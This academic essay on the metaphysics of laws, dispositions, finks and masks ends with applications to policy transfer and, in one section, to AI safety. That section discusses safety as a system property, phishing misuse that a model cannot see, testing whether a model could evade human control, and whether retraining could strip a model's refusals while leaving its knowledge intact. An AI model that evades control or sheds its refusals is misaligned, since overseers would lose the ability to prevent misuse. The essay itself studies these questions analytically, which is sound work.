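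The case for this view starts from the fact that we see a hammer hit a glass and the glass break, but never see a power that makes it break. If events alone settle what the laws are and what each thing would do, then adding powers makes no difference to anything we could detect. Its Humean defenders must still show that a summary of events can serve as a law, and in particular that it can distinguish laws from accidents, such as the fact that there are no ten-tonne spheres of gold.

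### Laws as the best summary

Lewis's solution is the *best-system account*, which builds on ideas from Mill and Frank Ramsey. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, state the account as the view that a law is an axiom or theorem of the true deductive system that best balances simplicity and strength. A deductive system is a set of axioms plus everything that follows from them, and it is stronger the more it implies about what happens.

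Suppose a small universe contains 1,000 pairs of charged balls, each pair a different distance apart. A list of the 1,000 forces is strong but very long, while "Every ball is a ball" is short but implies nothing about forces. Coulomb's formula takes one line and gives all 1,000 forces once we know the charges and distances, so it belongs to the best system.

The account also distinguishes the fact about gold spheres from the fact about uranium. To include the first, we would have to add an axiom that implies almost nothing else, but the second already follows from nuclear physics. Lewis later extended the account to chance by adding a third standard, *fit*, which is how probable a system makes the actual course of events. No short system could list when every muon decays, but a system that gives each muon a 37 per cent chance of decaying in the next microsecond is simple, and it fits a world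 where about 37 per cent of them do.

Different choices about how to measure simplicity and weigh it against strength could produce different laws. Lewis hoped that one system would be best by any reasonable standard. The success of physics with a few short equations supports this hope but doesn't guarantee it.

Bird's complaint that a regularity can't explain its own instances applies here too. Barry Loewer replies by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. The instances make the law true, much as the heights of the people in a room determine their average height. The law explains an instance by showing that it fits a pattern that covers many other events. This avoids circularity, but it won't satisfy anyone who wants to know what *made* the instance happen.

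### Dispositions as a by-product

On the Humean picture that Ellis and Lierse reject, a thing's dispositions depend on the laws as well as on its properties. A glass would break if something hit it hard enough because it has a certain molecular structure and the laws imply that things with that structure break when hit that hard. Lewis's analysis of dispositions needs only such structures, laws and conditionals.

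The same account applies to the clamped balls. Each has a charge, which the Humean treats as an ordinary property with no built-in direction. Coulomb's law, the rule for adding forces and Newton's second law together imply that a free ball would accelerate at 90 metres per second squared and that a clamped one will stay still. For the Humean, saying that a clamped ball is disposed to move away means that it would accelerate at that rate if it were free.

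On this view, if charges elsewhere in the universe had behaved differently throughout history, the best system might have contained a different formula, and this ball, exactly as it is now, might have had no disposition to repel its neighbour. Humeans accept this, and say dispositions are intrinsic only in the sense that exact duplicates *under the same laws* share them. Essentialists think a ball's power to repel shouldn't depend on what happens in other galaxies.

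### Strict laws and hedged applications

Capacities are attractive partly because laws seem to have so many exceptions. In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) deny that the laws of fundamental physics have any. They challenge Lange's example of a metal bar, which expands in proportion to the rise in its temperature unless somebody hammers on one end, a rigid case encloses four of its six sides, and so on. Earman and colleagues reply that this list is endless only in everyday language. In the language of physics, they say, the single condition that no outside stress acts on the bar's surface covers every case.

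They also deny that the rule about the bar is a law. Physicists derive it from laws plus an assumption about the particular case, and the hedge belongs to the assumption. In the same way, Kepler's ellipses follow from Newton's laws if we assume there are only two bodies. We can also use Newton's laws to work out how far to trust that assumption. Jupiter's pull on the Earth is never more than about 1/18,000 of the Sun's, so an ellipse is a good approximation to the Earth's orbit.

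According to Earman and Roberts, Hempel was making this point about applications when he raised the problem of hedges, although many philosophers cite him for the view that all laws need hedges. He asked whether an astronomer must rule out even angelic influences on a planet. He concluded that she need only state that the *total* force on the planet equals the gravitational force, which excludes every other force without listing any.

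This argument requires component forces to be real, because a law about the electric force alone is strictly true of the clamped balls only if that force exists. Cartwright had doubted that component forces are real, partly because she thought nobody can measure them. Earman and colleagues answer that a scale measures one, since it shows the 687 newtons with which gravity pulls on a 70-kilogram person standing on it, even though the total force on her is zero. This example is weaker than it looks, because a scale measures its own upward push. In a lift accelerating upward at 1 metre per second squared, it would show 757 newtons, although gravity would still pull with 687. We can work out the pull of gravity from the reading only if we already accept the rule for adding forces.

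Humeans also have to decide whether component forces are among the facts that the best system summarises. If they are, the world contains a push of 0.9 newtons on a ball that never moves, and a believer in powers will call this a power at work. If they aren't, Coulomb's law is just a step in calculating the total force, and the system as a whole has to match the motions. The second option seems better for the Humean, because no single axiom of a best system has to describe a visible regularity.

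Cartwright answers that even Newton's second law may need a hedge. She doubts that acceleration always equals total force divided by mass, because real situations may contain influences that no theory covers. Earman and Roberts object that if she is right, no set of theories could reliably predict anything. Their objection seems too strong, since the unknown influences might be negligible inside a well-shielded machine, which is where Cartwright expects reliable predictions. But she hasn't shown that such influences exist, and physicists usually respond to a persistent exception by looking for a better law.

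A realist about dispositions could also grant that the laws are strict. Kistler (2020), in *Laws, Exceptions and Dispositions*, treats laws as universal relations between properties, which give things dispositions. In exceptional situations, a disposition shows itself in an unusual way or not at all, but the law still holds.

### Shielded experiments without capacities

Cartwright argues that the results of shielded experiments would be useless elsewhere unless the experiments measured capacities. Earman and colleagues describe how a team that believed only in regularities could have designed Gravity Probe B. The team would already accept laws relating forces to torques and torques to drift. It would reduce every known source of torque to nearly zero, attribute the remaining drift to curved space-time, and use that drift to test a proposed law relating drift to curvature.

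This reasoning assumes that the team hasn't overlooked another cause of drift, but Cartwright's account also has to assume that no unknown capacity is at work. The team had overlooked the voltage patches on the spheres, and a belief in capacities would not have revealed them. Cartwright also argues that regularities can't show scientists which factors to control, because the detailed ones are too entangled. Earman and colleagues reply that the factors are equally entangled for her, and that she can't even assume they combine by strict rules.

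Powers also do not help to justify inferring from one experiment to the next case. Hume pointed out that even if we explain past events by secret powers, we still need a reason to expect the same powers in similar-looking things tomorrow. Cartwright replies that scientists always start out knowing about many capacities, but a Humean can reply that they also start out knowing about many regularities.

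Psillos (2003), in *Cartwright's Realist Toil*, argues that laws, even if they are brute regularities, are the most plausible explanation of why things have the capacities they do. He also doubts that capacities are indispensable. Cartwright compared her argument for them to Wilfrid Sellars's argument that we need unobservable entities to explain what we observe, but Psillos finds important differences. A realist about capacities can answer that the regularities themselves need explaining. If repelling other electrons is part of what it is to be an electron, it is no surprise that all electrons do it, whereas for the Humean this is a brute fact about an enormous number of particles.

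The realist also answers, more specifically, that the engineer takes from the laboratory the *contribution* that charge makes, and that a contribution cancelled by another force is not a regularity in how anything moves. But Mill, whom Cartwright claims as an ally, may have had a Humean account of contributions. Christoph Schmidt-Petri makes this case in a chapter of *Nancy Cartwright's Philosophy of Science* (Hartmann, Hoefer and Bovens 2008), arguing that Mill spoke of "tendencies" only where causes acting together produce the same result as they would acting one after the other.

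Suppose a stream would raise the water in a reservoir by 10 centimetres a day and a drain would lower it by 10. If both run for a day, the level ends where it began, just as it would if the stream ran for one day and the drain for the next. On Schmidt-Petri's reading of Mill, someone who says that the stream "tends" to raise the level is reporting this regularity in how the two causes combine. Mill doesn't use the word for chemical reactions, where the joint result is nothing like the separate ones. This seems a good answer for forces and reservoirs. Where causes don't combine in such an orderly way, the Humean can't say what each one contributes, but the capacity realist can't calculate the result either.

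### The hedge inside the capacity

A law about capacities looks strict because every charged ball has the capacity to repel others, whether or not it moves. In *Can Capacities rescue us from Ceteris Paribus Laws?*, Schrenk tries to write out such a law in full. He doesn't take sides between Humeans and believers in powers, but Humeans can use his result.

To test whether a charged ball has a capacity, we need to know when the capacity shows. If it is the capacity to accelerate away at a certain rate whenever another charge is at a certain distance, a clamped ball lacks it, so we have to add *ceteris paribus* to the description of the capacity instead of to the law. It is then strictly true that every charged ball has this capacity, but nobody can predict how a ball will move without knowing whether other things are equal.

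Cartwright could reply that this description is too narrow, because a capacity has no single manifestation. Schrenk answers that scientists work out what an apparatus will do by listing the relevant factors, and they couldn't include charge in the list if they knew only that it leads to highly varied behaviour. They need at least one typical trigger and one typical effect.

Hüttemann offers the realist a better reply, which is to describe what the ball does in complete isolation and use a rule of composition for everything else. Schrenk himself notes that nothing can mask the *total* force, because by definition no force is left to oppose it. This removes the hedge in mechanics, but it relies on a strict rule for adding forces, which a Humean can include in the best system.

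Outside mechanics, a law may have to allow for two kinds of exception. Haemoglobin binds oxygen, other things being equal, but damaged haemoglobin may have lost the capacity to do so, and intact haemoglobin may have the capacity and still fail to bind oxygen because there is too much carbon monoxide. The difference matters to a doctor because clearing the gas helps only in the second case. The realist distinguishes the cases by whether the capacity is still present, and the Humean by whether the molecule still has the structure that the laws connect with binding oxygen.

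### Laws for the other sciences

Earman and colleagues don't think economics or biology has strict laws, and they reject laws hedged with "other things being equal" as untestable. They argue that explaining every exception isn't enough to confirm a hedged law. A chemist could give an independent explanation of why each white poison is dangerous, but white substances still aren't safe to eat "other things being equal". They suggest that an oncologist who says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, is abbreviating more precise findings, for instance that smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers and that compounds in smoke make cells cancerous in the laboratory.

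Lange objects that a hedge can have a definite meaning even if nobody can spell it out. Chemists may say that a rule holds unless the compound is "a network solid or a polymer or something like that", and they know from their training which cases count. "Network solid" gets its meaning from the same kind of shared understanding. Earman and Roberts worry that a scientific community could quietly change what counts as interference whenever data contradicted a hedged law, as some critics say psychoanalysts do. Kowalenko (2011) defends hedged laws with examples from epidemiological studies of nutrition.

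Lewis's own account leaves little room for laws of economics, because he allowed only the most basic natural properties in the axioms. Without a limit like this, we could invent a word, F, for whatever exists in a world exactly like ours. "Everything is F" would then be a single short axiom that implies every truth, so it would beat every other system.

In 2009, Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender proposed a "better best system", which makes lawhood relative to a choice of basic kinds and gives physics no privilege. The best system gives the laws of physics if the basic kinds are mass and charge, and the laws of economics if they are prices, goods and buyers. The laws of economics are then laws in their own right, even if nobody can derive them from physics. Ten years earlier, Earman and Roberts had sketched a similar idea, suggesting that a generalisation functions as a law of a science if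 it would be an axiom of the best system in a world that the science's vocabulary described completely.

Suppose demand for a good rises on 1,000 occasions while supply stays the same. The price rises on 960 of them. On 15 of the others, a government has frozen prices, and the remaining 25 involve earthquakes, epidemics and other disasters. Economists have a term for price freezes, so they can exclude them with one short clause. The rule that the price rises then holds in 960 of 985 cases, or about 97 per cent. They can't exclude the disasters in economic terms, and adding a clause for each one would make the system much more complicated. The best system could therefore contain the statistical claim that prices rise in about 97 per cent of cases. If we relax Lewis's demand for truth, it could instead contain the simple rule, despite its few errors.

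Earman and Roberts set similar standards for a useful hedged law. It must be at least approximately true in most of its intended cases, and it must not fail in a way that the science's own methods can produce at will. The bare rule about demand and prices fails the second test because a price freeze reliably makes it fail, so economists should state that exception in the law.

This tolerance allows too many laws. Someone could choose F as a basic kind, and "everything is F" would be a law relative to that choice. Cohen and Callender can say that such laws are harmless because no science has any use for them. A realist will ask why some kinds are useful and others aren't, and will suggest that the members of a useful kind have the same capacities. This is reasonable for chemistry, but less convincing for a kind like "money", which includes coins, paper and entries in a bank's computer.

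### Summaries of what powers can do

In work from 2017, Heather Demarest and Samuel Kimpton-Nye each combine powers with a best-system account of laws. They agree with the essentialists that powers are fundamental, but hold that laws only summarise them. For Demarest, the laws are the axioms that best systematise every possible arrangement of the world's powers, including those that never occur.

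In a universe that only ever contains one electron, nothing repels anything, so the best summary of what happens there doesn't include Coulomb's law. On the mixed view, the electron still has its power, and the best summary of what electrons could do includes how two of them would repel each other. Humeans can reply that we believe Coulomb's law holds in such a universe because we live in this one.

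The mixed view also deals with Vetter's objection that Bird could derive only a separate law for each distance and each pair of charges. Coulomb's formula is the shortest way to summarise those specific dispositions, so it belongs to the best system. The rule for adding forces can be part of the same summary, because the possible arrangements include many with several charges. That seems to help with Corry's problem, since no power has to produce the rule. But the view still needs powers to explain what happens in each arrangement, so the dispute over whether powers necessitate their effects or only tend toward them remains. The view also implies that laws produce nothing, which conflicts with the idea that they govern events.

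### What could decide between them

No experiment can directly decide between a Humean and a realist who accept the same laws, because they predict the same measurements. The orderliness of the world doesn't decide between them either. Cartwright and Merlussi (2016) argue that order is compatible with contingency on a Humean view of laws, on Bird's view of powers and on Cartwright's view of capacities.

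Evidence bears on whether the laws are strict. After their success with Neptune, astronomers looked for another planet to explain why Mercury's orbit turned by an extra 43 arcseconds a century. They found none, and general relativity eventually explained the extra turning. Such successes favour strict laws over Cartwright's claim that some influences escape every theory, and a long series of failures would favour her claim. Even those failures would not establish powers, because a Humean could say that the best summary of an untidy world is a weak one. The choice between powers and regularities seems to depend mainly on whether a brute pattern is harder to accept than an unobservable power.

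Humeans and capacity realists differ less in their practical advice than in their metaphysics. Earman and colleagues even allow that we can usefully read Lewis's laws as ascribing capacities, as long as what happens settles which capacities there are. Suppose that workers in one country who breathe a certain dust get lung disease twice as often as other workers, and nobody has collected figures in a second country. A capacity realist would expect the dust to contribute to disease there too, and would look for anything that might counteract it, such as better ventilation. A Humean would agree if known laws about how the dust damages lung tissue covered both countries. If nobody knew how the dust did its damage, she would have less reason to extend the finding and would want figures from the second country first.

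## Whether a disposition depends on the thing alone or also on its surroundings

A disposition that depends only on the thing itself goes wherever the thing goes, as long as the laws of nature stay the same. One that depends partly on the surroundings can disappear when the thing moves, even if nothing inside it changes. Anyone who tests a thing in one place to use it in another therefore needs to know whether it will keep the disposition.

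Lewis held that all dispositions are intrinsic, so exact duplicates, such as the sorcerer's glass and its unprotected neighbours, must share them. He attributed the disposition that protects Willie, a weakling with a very big brother, to the brother, because an exact copy of Willie with no brother would be an easy victim. His verdict also fits the fact that a bully could not detect the danger by examining Willie, and would have to get the brother out of the way to attack Willie safely.

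But Lewis introduces Willie as a dangerous man to mess with, which seems true. If being dangerous is a disposition, Willie has a disposition that his duplicate lacks.

### Keys, weights and vulnerable soldiers

Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic. One of her examples is a key's power to open a particular front door. If a locksmith replaces the lock, the key loses that power, although its shape and metal stay the same.

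Another example is weight, which she defined as a disposition to make a properly built scale show a certain reading in whatever gravitational field the thing is in. A 70-kilogram astronaut presses on a scale with about 687 newtons on the Earth and 113 on the Moon. A third example is vulnerability. If only one of two exactly duplicate soldiers stands behind a wall, only the other is vulnerable. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, finds these last two examples compelling. He points out that even an intrinsic disposition may need suitable surroundings to show. But being in certain surroundings is part of what it is to have an extrinsic disposition.

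In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) disputes McKitrick's definition and her examples. A defender of Lewis can also accept each example but assign the disposition to something larger. Lewis noted that dispositions often come in pairs. When he looks at a certain disc, he has a sensation of yellow. We can say that the disc is disposed to cause the sensation, that he is disposed to have it, or that the two together are disposed to produce it when they meet. Similarly, we can say that the key and the lock together are disposed to open the door. An exact duplicate of the pair would have the same disposition, so the disposition is intrinsic to the pair.

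Thinking in pairs also helps explain why a disposition sometimes fails to produce its effect. If a lock jams whenever a key touches it, the door stays shut, but the fault is in the lock, not the key. Lewis made a similar point about "killer yellow", a shade Saul Kripke imagined that instantly kills anyone who looks at it. A surface of that shade can still be disposed to look yellow to people with working eyes, even though they would die before it could look yellow to them.

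Reassigning the key's disposition to the key and lock together causes few problems, because it is clear where each object begins and ends. Reassigning vulnerability causes more. A soldier's vulnerability depends on his armour, the wall, his comrades and the enemy's weapons. If we include everything that matters, the disposition belongs to the whole battlefield, and a commander can't use it to decide which soldier to protect first.

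Another option for weight is to put the surroundings into the description of the disposition. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, describes a metallurgist who sorts metal rods by whether they break when dropped from about 1.5 metres. Her laboratory is at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero, and some rods that break there would survive the same fall in her kitchen. Taking such a rod home doesn't change its dispositions. It is still disposed to break if dropped in extreme cold, and it was never disposed to break if dropped at room temperature. Likewise, wherever the astronaut is, he is disposed to press down with 687 newtons in the Earth's gravity and 113 in the Moon's. A physicist would probably prefer this description because it covers every gravitational field at once, but someone building a floor for the astronaut still has to find out which field it will be in.

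Accepting extrinsic dispositions doesn't mean accepting that their causal bases are extrinsic too. Contessa (2010) separates these two claims in *Do Extrinsic Dispositions Need Extrinsic Causal Bases?* and says philosophers often conflate them. For example, a key's intrinsic shape turns the lock, even if the key's power to open a particular door also depends on that door having the right lock. Even perfect measurements of the key wouldn't tell us which door it opens.

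### Whether a thing can contain its own mask

Packing and sorcerers are outside the things they protect. Bird described a case where the interferer is harder to separate from the thing. An irascible man believes that anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug whenever someone provokes him, the drug is a fink, because it changes the brain state that makes him irascible. Bird thinks that if the man merely restrains himself, he stays irascible throughout and his self-control is a mask. But his self-control seems as much a part of him as his temper.

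Choi and Handfield deny that a disposition can have an internal fink or mask. Choi imagines a triangular object made of a strange material that turns into a rectangle as soon as anyone counts its corners. The object is a triangle until someone starts counting, even though a count would not give three. Handfield considers a glass with a built-in enchantment that turns it to rubber when anything hits it. To him, this glass seems sturdy in an odd way rather than fragile. So a shape can coexist with an internal property that spoils the usual test for it, but fragility can't. Handfield's explanation is that calling something fragile is a claim about its *whole* internal state. A protective enchantment changes that state, whereas being a triangle is only one aspect of an object's internal state.

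Handfield and Bird support this with an example. Joon can't digest lactose, the sugar in milk, because his body doesn't make the enzyme lactase. He sometimes mixes lactase into a milky drink and feels fine afterwards, but he is still lactose intolerant. The added enzyme masks his intolerance. Jim's body makes lactase naturally. If an internal enzyme could also be a mask, we would have to say that Jim is lactose intolerant too and that his own enzyme masks it. Nearly every disposition to stay healthy would then be a mask for some illness.

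On the other side, Ashwell (2010), in *Superficial dispositionalism*, argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept internal ones. Her example is a berry with poisonous flesh and a skin that nobody can digest. People can swallow it whole without harm, but it seems natural to say the berry is poisonous and its skin protects them. Randolph Clarke gives the case of a strong man who acquires an internal condition that drains his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. Until he touches one, his muscles are as good as any weightlifter's, so Clarke thinks he is still strong.

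Choi replies that the same reasoning would ascribe dispositions to things that lack them. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes other metals rust, but a thin film of oxide forms on its surface and protects the rest. A bird's weight would normally make it fall, but it can fly. If Clarke's man is strong, Choi says, then aluminium is disposed to rust and a healthy bird is disposed to fall.

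Matthew Tugby tries to distinguish these cases using the example of a robot. It carries enough charge to kill anyone who touches it, but a device inside it disconnects the battery at the first touch. If an engineer removes the device and changes nothing else, the robot is plainly disposed to electrocute people. Tugby argues that it must have had this disposition all along, because removing a part gave it only an absence, and an absence can't be the source of a disposition. He concludes that a disposition has an internal fink or mask if two conditions hold: the thing has a part that we would ordinarily think gives it the disposition, and we could remove the interferer without adding anything to the thing. Aluminium fails the second condition because it forms its film by nature, so we could stop the film only by turning the metal into something else, such as an alloy. Tugby accepts that the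 bird is disposed to fall, since it has to work to stay up.

The claim about absences is the weak point. Lewis deliberately allowed absences to be part of a causal basis because they make a causal difference to what happens. A rowing boat with its drain plug in place doesn't seem disposed to fill with water. Pulling out the plug gives it that disposition without adding anything to the boat.

Kittle instead thinks it is absurd to give a thing two opposite dispositions only if both apply in the same circumstances and both have to show nearly every time. If a bird must fly in 90 per cent of cases to count as disposed to fly, it can't also be disposed to fall in most of them. Clarke also describes himself as a boy playing American football, disposed both to carry the ball to the goal line and to drop it while running. If the first disposition requires success in only 30 per cent of attempts and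 the second requires a drop in only 20 per cent, he can have both, and one will sometimes mask the other. This works well for dispositions that often fail to show, but it doesn't help with Ashwell's berry, which is always harmless while its skin is intact.

### Following a rule in spite of mistakes

The dispute about internal masks affects an old puzzle about meaning. In his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Kripke described a function called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, his answers so far would be the same whether he meant *plus* or *quus*. Mistakes are a problem for the natural reply that he meant plus because he is disposed to answer 125, and not 5, when asked for 68 plus 57. If a person's dispositions settle which rule he follows, someone who is disposed to forget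 to carry is correctly following a strange rule of his own.

C. B. Martin and John Heil answered in 1998 that the person does have a disposition to give correct sums, but that finks or masks sometimes stop it from showing. Handfield and Bird accept this when a loud noise makes somebody slip, but they object that many causes of error are internal and permanent. Saul, the person in their example, has a poor memory and answers 456 instead of 466 when he adds 189 and 277. Some sums would take him 200 years, and he will die before he could finish them. If an object with a permanent internal mask lacks the disposition, as Jim lacks lactose intolerance, then Saul has no general disposition to add correctly.

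Handfield and Bird also consider what follows if Saul can have the disposition anyway. Lewis had allowed that one thing could be disposed both to break and not to break. Saul would then be disposed to answer 466 and also disposed to answer 456, and we would need a reason to say that only the first disposition shows which rule he is following. They call this the privileging problem. A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display suggests one solution. Its processor could add longer numbers if it had a bigger display and more memory, so we might say that the processor follows the rule and the other parts merely limit it. But we would still have to justify choosing the processor alone over the processor and memory together. For a calculator, we can appeal to its designers' intentions. Handfield and Bird think that evolution might play a similar role for a brain, and they don't claim that the problem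 is insoluble. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, observes that Kripke's arguments have kept inspiring new versions of the dispositional account.

### Johansen's account of contributions

Johansen (2025), in *Having a Disposition and Making a Contribution*, defines dispositions in a way that allows for internal masks but doesn't require fundamental powers. Like Manley and Wasserman, he counts cases, but he holds fixed just one of the thing's intrinsic properties, P. The cases are all the situations the laws of nature allow in which something with P is in the thing's place at that time. Everything else about it can vary, including its other internal properties. The thing is disposed to M when C if, for some such P, whatever has P does M in a large enough proportion of the cases where C holds.

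For Ashwell's berry, P is the chemical make-up of the flesh. Suppose people eat 1,000 possible berries with this flesh. If 400 have the protective skin and harm nobody, and 570 of the other 600 make people ill, the proportion is 57 per cent, and the actual berry plausibly counts as poisonous. If we instead hold *all* of its intrinsic properties fixed, every berry has the skin and the proportion falls to about zero. Borrowing Ashwell's term, Johansen calls the berry poisonous but not *superficially* poisonous.

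A property's contribution, in his terminology, is the set of situations that the property allows. It isn't a push, as contributions are in Mumford and Anjum's vector model, and a Humean can accept it. Two contributions combine by overlapping. For example, John has a long-standing habit of rambling when nervous and has firmly resolved to stop. Most possible people with the habit ramble when nervous, but few with both the habit and the resolve do. John is therefore disposed to ramble when nervous and also disposed not to, and his resolve masks his disposition to ramble. Bird's man who bites his tongue would be a similar case.

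Choi objects that views like this make disposition words useless. If food scientists found a lethal compound in every grain of rice, thoroughly mixed with its antidote, rice would be poisonous on Johansen's account. Johansen replies that a host who tells his guests the rice isn't poisonous is talking about its superficial disposition, which is the only one that matters to people eating it. This seems right, and the other disposition would matter to a manufacturer who planned to extract part of the grain.

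Johansen's definition needs a limit on which properties can be P. Without one, it would count a rubber boot as fragile. The boot has the property of being either made of thin porcelain or exactly like that very boot, and nearly all the possible things with that property are porcelain, most of which would break if struck. Johansen could exclude such invented properties the way Lewis kept them out of the axioms of his best system. Like the earlier proportion views, Johansen's definition also needs a way to compare proportions of infinite sets, which he assumes someone can find.

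### Safety as a property of systems

Engineers face the same question about safety. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of systems, not of their components. Engineers can't tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one valve. They can establish the pressure at which the valve opens and how often it sticks, but whether opening is safe depends on what is in the pipe and where the valve releases it. Identical valves might prevent an explosion in one plant and release poisonous gas in another.

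Leveson argues that a system can fail even when its parts all work as specified. The Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, most likely because its software registered a brief signal from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still high above the ground. Leveson stresses that the legs and the software both behaved as their designers had specified. The designers had overlooked how the two would interact, so more reliable parts would not have saved the craft.

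Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a similar claim about AI models, mainly about deliberate misuse. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are on a linked page. The harm is in the page, which the model isn't shown. An honest manager could ask for the same message word for word, so to refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

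In an argument from duplicates, two copies of a model receive the same request and produce the same text, but only one of them helps a criminal. The disposition to write persuasive emails is therefore intrinsic to the model, while the disposition to help criminals depends on who is using it and for what. An agent that can browse the web could open a link in the request before writing, which would often expose a fraud. But web access is also part of the model's surroundings, and a criminal can add the link after the email is written.

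Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the argument to biological weapons, since most of the questions an attacker would need to ask are about general biology. They conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, should be outside the model. A company that runs a model can also review hundreds of requests from an account together, which gives it much more information than the model gets from a single request.

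They allow for exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model that refuses to make them is safer in every setting. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model can't detect whether the subject has consented. A developer can still have the model refuse all nude images, and they think this is justified even though it blocks legitimate ones, whereas refusing all emails would not be.

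In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse some requests is worthwhile. But O'Keefe is right to separate where a harm arises from where it is best to prevent it. In Willie's case, the danger comes from his brother, but the easiest precaution may be to put a warning sign on Willie.

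The division between the two approaches persists in research on AI. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast the "downstream" work of traditional safety engineers with "upstream" work on the most advanced models. Engineers assessing a self-driving car specify the roads, speed limits and weather it must handle, whereas researchers assessing a large language model typically ask questions that aren't tied to a particular use, such as whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

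### What a test of the model alone can show

Testing a model alone can show that it is able to do something. If testers get it to produce working instructions for a bomb, an exact copy can produce them too given the same input, whatever company runs it. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability, because what it can do may also depend on its surroundings. A model that can't complete a cyberattack in a test without tools might manage it with a web browser, a place to run code and a skilled user.

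Testing a model alone can't show how well it will work with a particular safeguard. Suppose testers send 1,000 dangerous requests to each of two models. Model A gives harmful answers to 40 of them and model B to 20, so B looks safer. The developer then adds a filter that checks every answer. It stops 36 of A's 40 harmful answers, because most of them are crude, but only 10 of B's 20, which are subtler. Users now receive 4 harmful answers from the system with A and 10 from the system with B, even though neither model has changed.

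To find out whether a safety property belongs to the model alone or to a larger system, testers first have to state the manifestation precisely. "Writes a convincing email" and "causes someone to lose money" are different manifestations, and only the second depends on whether the bank blocks the payment. Testers also have to say what they count as the object, as Handfield and Bird did with the uranium and its safety mechanism. They can then put exact copies of the model in different surroundings, varying the tools, instructions, users and filters one at a time and in combination. If the property stays nearly the same across all the settings that matter, they can reasonably treat it as the model's own. Otherwise, they should attribute it to the larger system and find out which parts it depends on.

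Such experiments don't settle whether safety training removes a dangerous disposition or only masks it. For Choi and Handfield, a model that reliably refuses to explain how to make a bomb isn't disposed to explain it, even if it has the necessary knowledge. Ashwell and Johansen could say that the model does have the disposition and that its training is an internal mask, like the berry's skin. The difference may not matter to a user who can only send the model text. It matters more to a developer who plans to release a copy that other people can retrain, because she needs to know whether they could remove the refusals and leave the knowledge intact.

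## Whether an effect found in one setting will appear in another

A cause can keep its disposition in a new place and still not produce its usual effect, because a necessary condition may be missing or something may interfere. A food supplement, for example, can nourish a child in any village, but only if the child eats it. Governments face this problem whenever they copy a programme that worked elsewhere.

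Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, separates three claims that people often confuse: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good randomised trial can establish the first claim, because random assignment balances other factors between the groups. But Hardie and Cartwright argue in *Evidence alone is not enough* (2012) that success in one place is evidence about another only if it is relevant there. To judge its relevance, we need to know how the policy produced its effect and which *support factors* it needed. These are conditions that must be present for a cause to have its effect, as oxygen must be present for a match to light.

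### A nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

The Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project began in southern India in 1980 with a $32 million loan (World Bank, *India Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project*). It combined extra food, health care and lessons for mothers on feeding their children, in rural areas with about 9 million people. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators attributed half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, calls it one of very few programmes anywhere to have reduced malnutrition on a large scale over a long period.

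Bangladesh started a project on the same model in 1995. Local women weighed children under two every month, gave extra food to those growing too slowly, and advised mothers. The designers blamed malnutrition on poor feeding habits at least as much as on poverty, so they expected most of the benefit to come from the advice. They aimed to cut severe malnutrition by 40 per cent and moderate malnutrition by 25 per cent.

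After six years, the charity Save the Children found as much malnutrition in the project areas as outside them. The World Bank's evaluators compared the project areas with similar places in a national survey and also found no significant effect on average, although the most malnourished children benefited. Malnutrition had fallen across the whole country, including in the project areas, as harvests improved and rice became cheaper.

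White (2009), in *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation*, goes through the steps by which the project was supposed to work. He had led the Bank's evaluation, the World Bank's *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, which supplies most of the figures. Attendance was good, since over 90 per cent of young children came to at least some weighing sessions. Several later steps failed:

- Staff did not feed about 70 per cent of the children who qualified for food. When evaluators showed them sample growth charts, most could not pick out the right children.
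- Some families used the food to replace a meal or gave it to somebody else. About a third of the pregnant women who received a supplement shared it.
- Mothers learned the advice but often didn't follow it, because they lacked money or time or because their mothers-in-law objected. One group told investigators that they might do as the project advised once their mothers-in-law had died.
- Many mothers didn't control the food. Men did the shopping, and only 17 per cent of married women in households headed by men made the decisions about daily purchases. Among those who lived with their mothers-in-law, the figure was 10 per cent.

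Cartwright thinks the planners relied on too concrete a principle, that children will be better nourished if their mothers learn about nutrition and the project supplies food. That was true in Tamil Nadu but not in Bangladesh. The two places may still share a more abstract principle, that children do better if the person who learns about nutrition gives them *extra* food, controls what the family buys and who eats it, and puts the child first. On her account, the mothers and the food met these conditions in Tamil Nadu but often did not in Bangladesh. Hardie and Cartwright add that if the planners had described the Indian programme as training whoever runs the household, they would have known to look for the mother-in-law.

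*Warranting the use of causal claims* distinguishes this kind of abstraction from using ceteris paribus clauses. In practice, a planner who believes the abstract principle has a reason to find out who does the shopping, while one who believes that the project's food improves nutrition "other things being equal" has no particular reason to do so.

The influence of mothers-in-law doesn't fully explain the difference, however, because only a minority of the women lived with one, and staff who can't read a growth chart would weaken a programme anywhere. The size of the original effect is also unclear. White points out that nobody had studied the Tamil Nadu programme to modern standards, so some of the apparent difference between the two places may come from overestimating the first success. The Bank nevertheless expanded the Bangladesh project nationally before anyone had evaluated it, and the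 national programme closed early.

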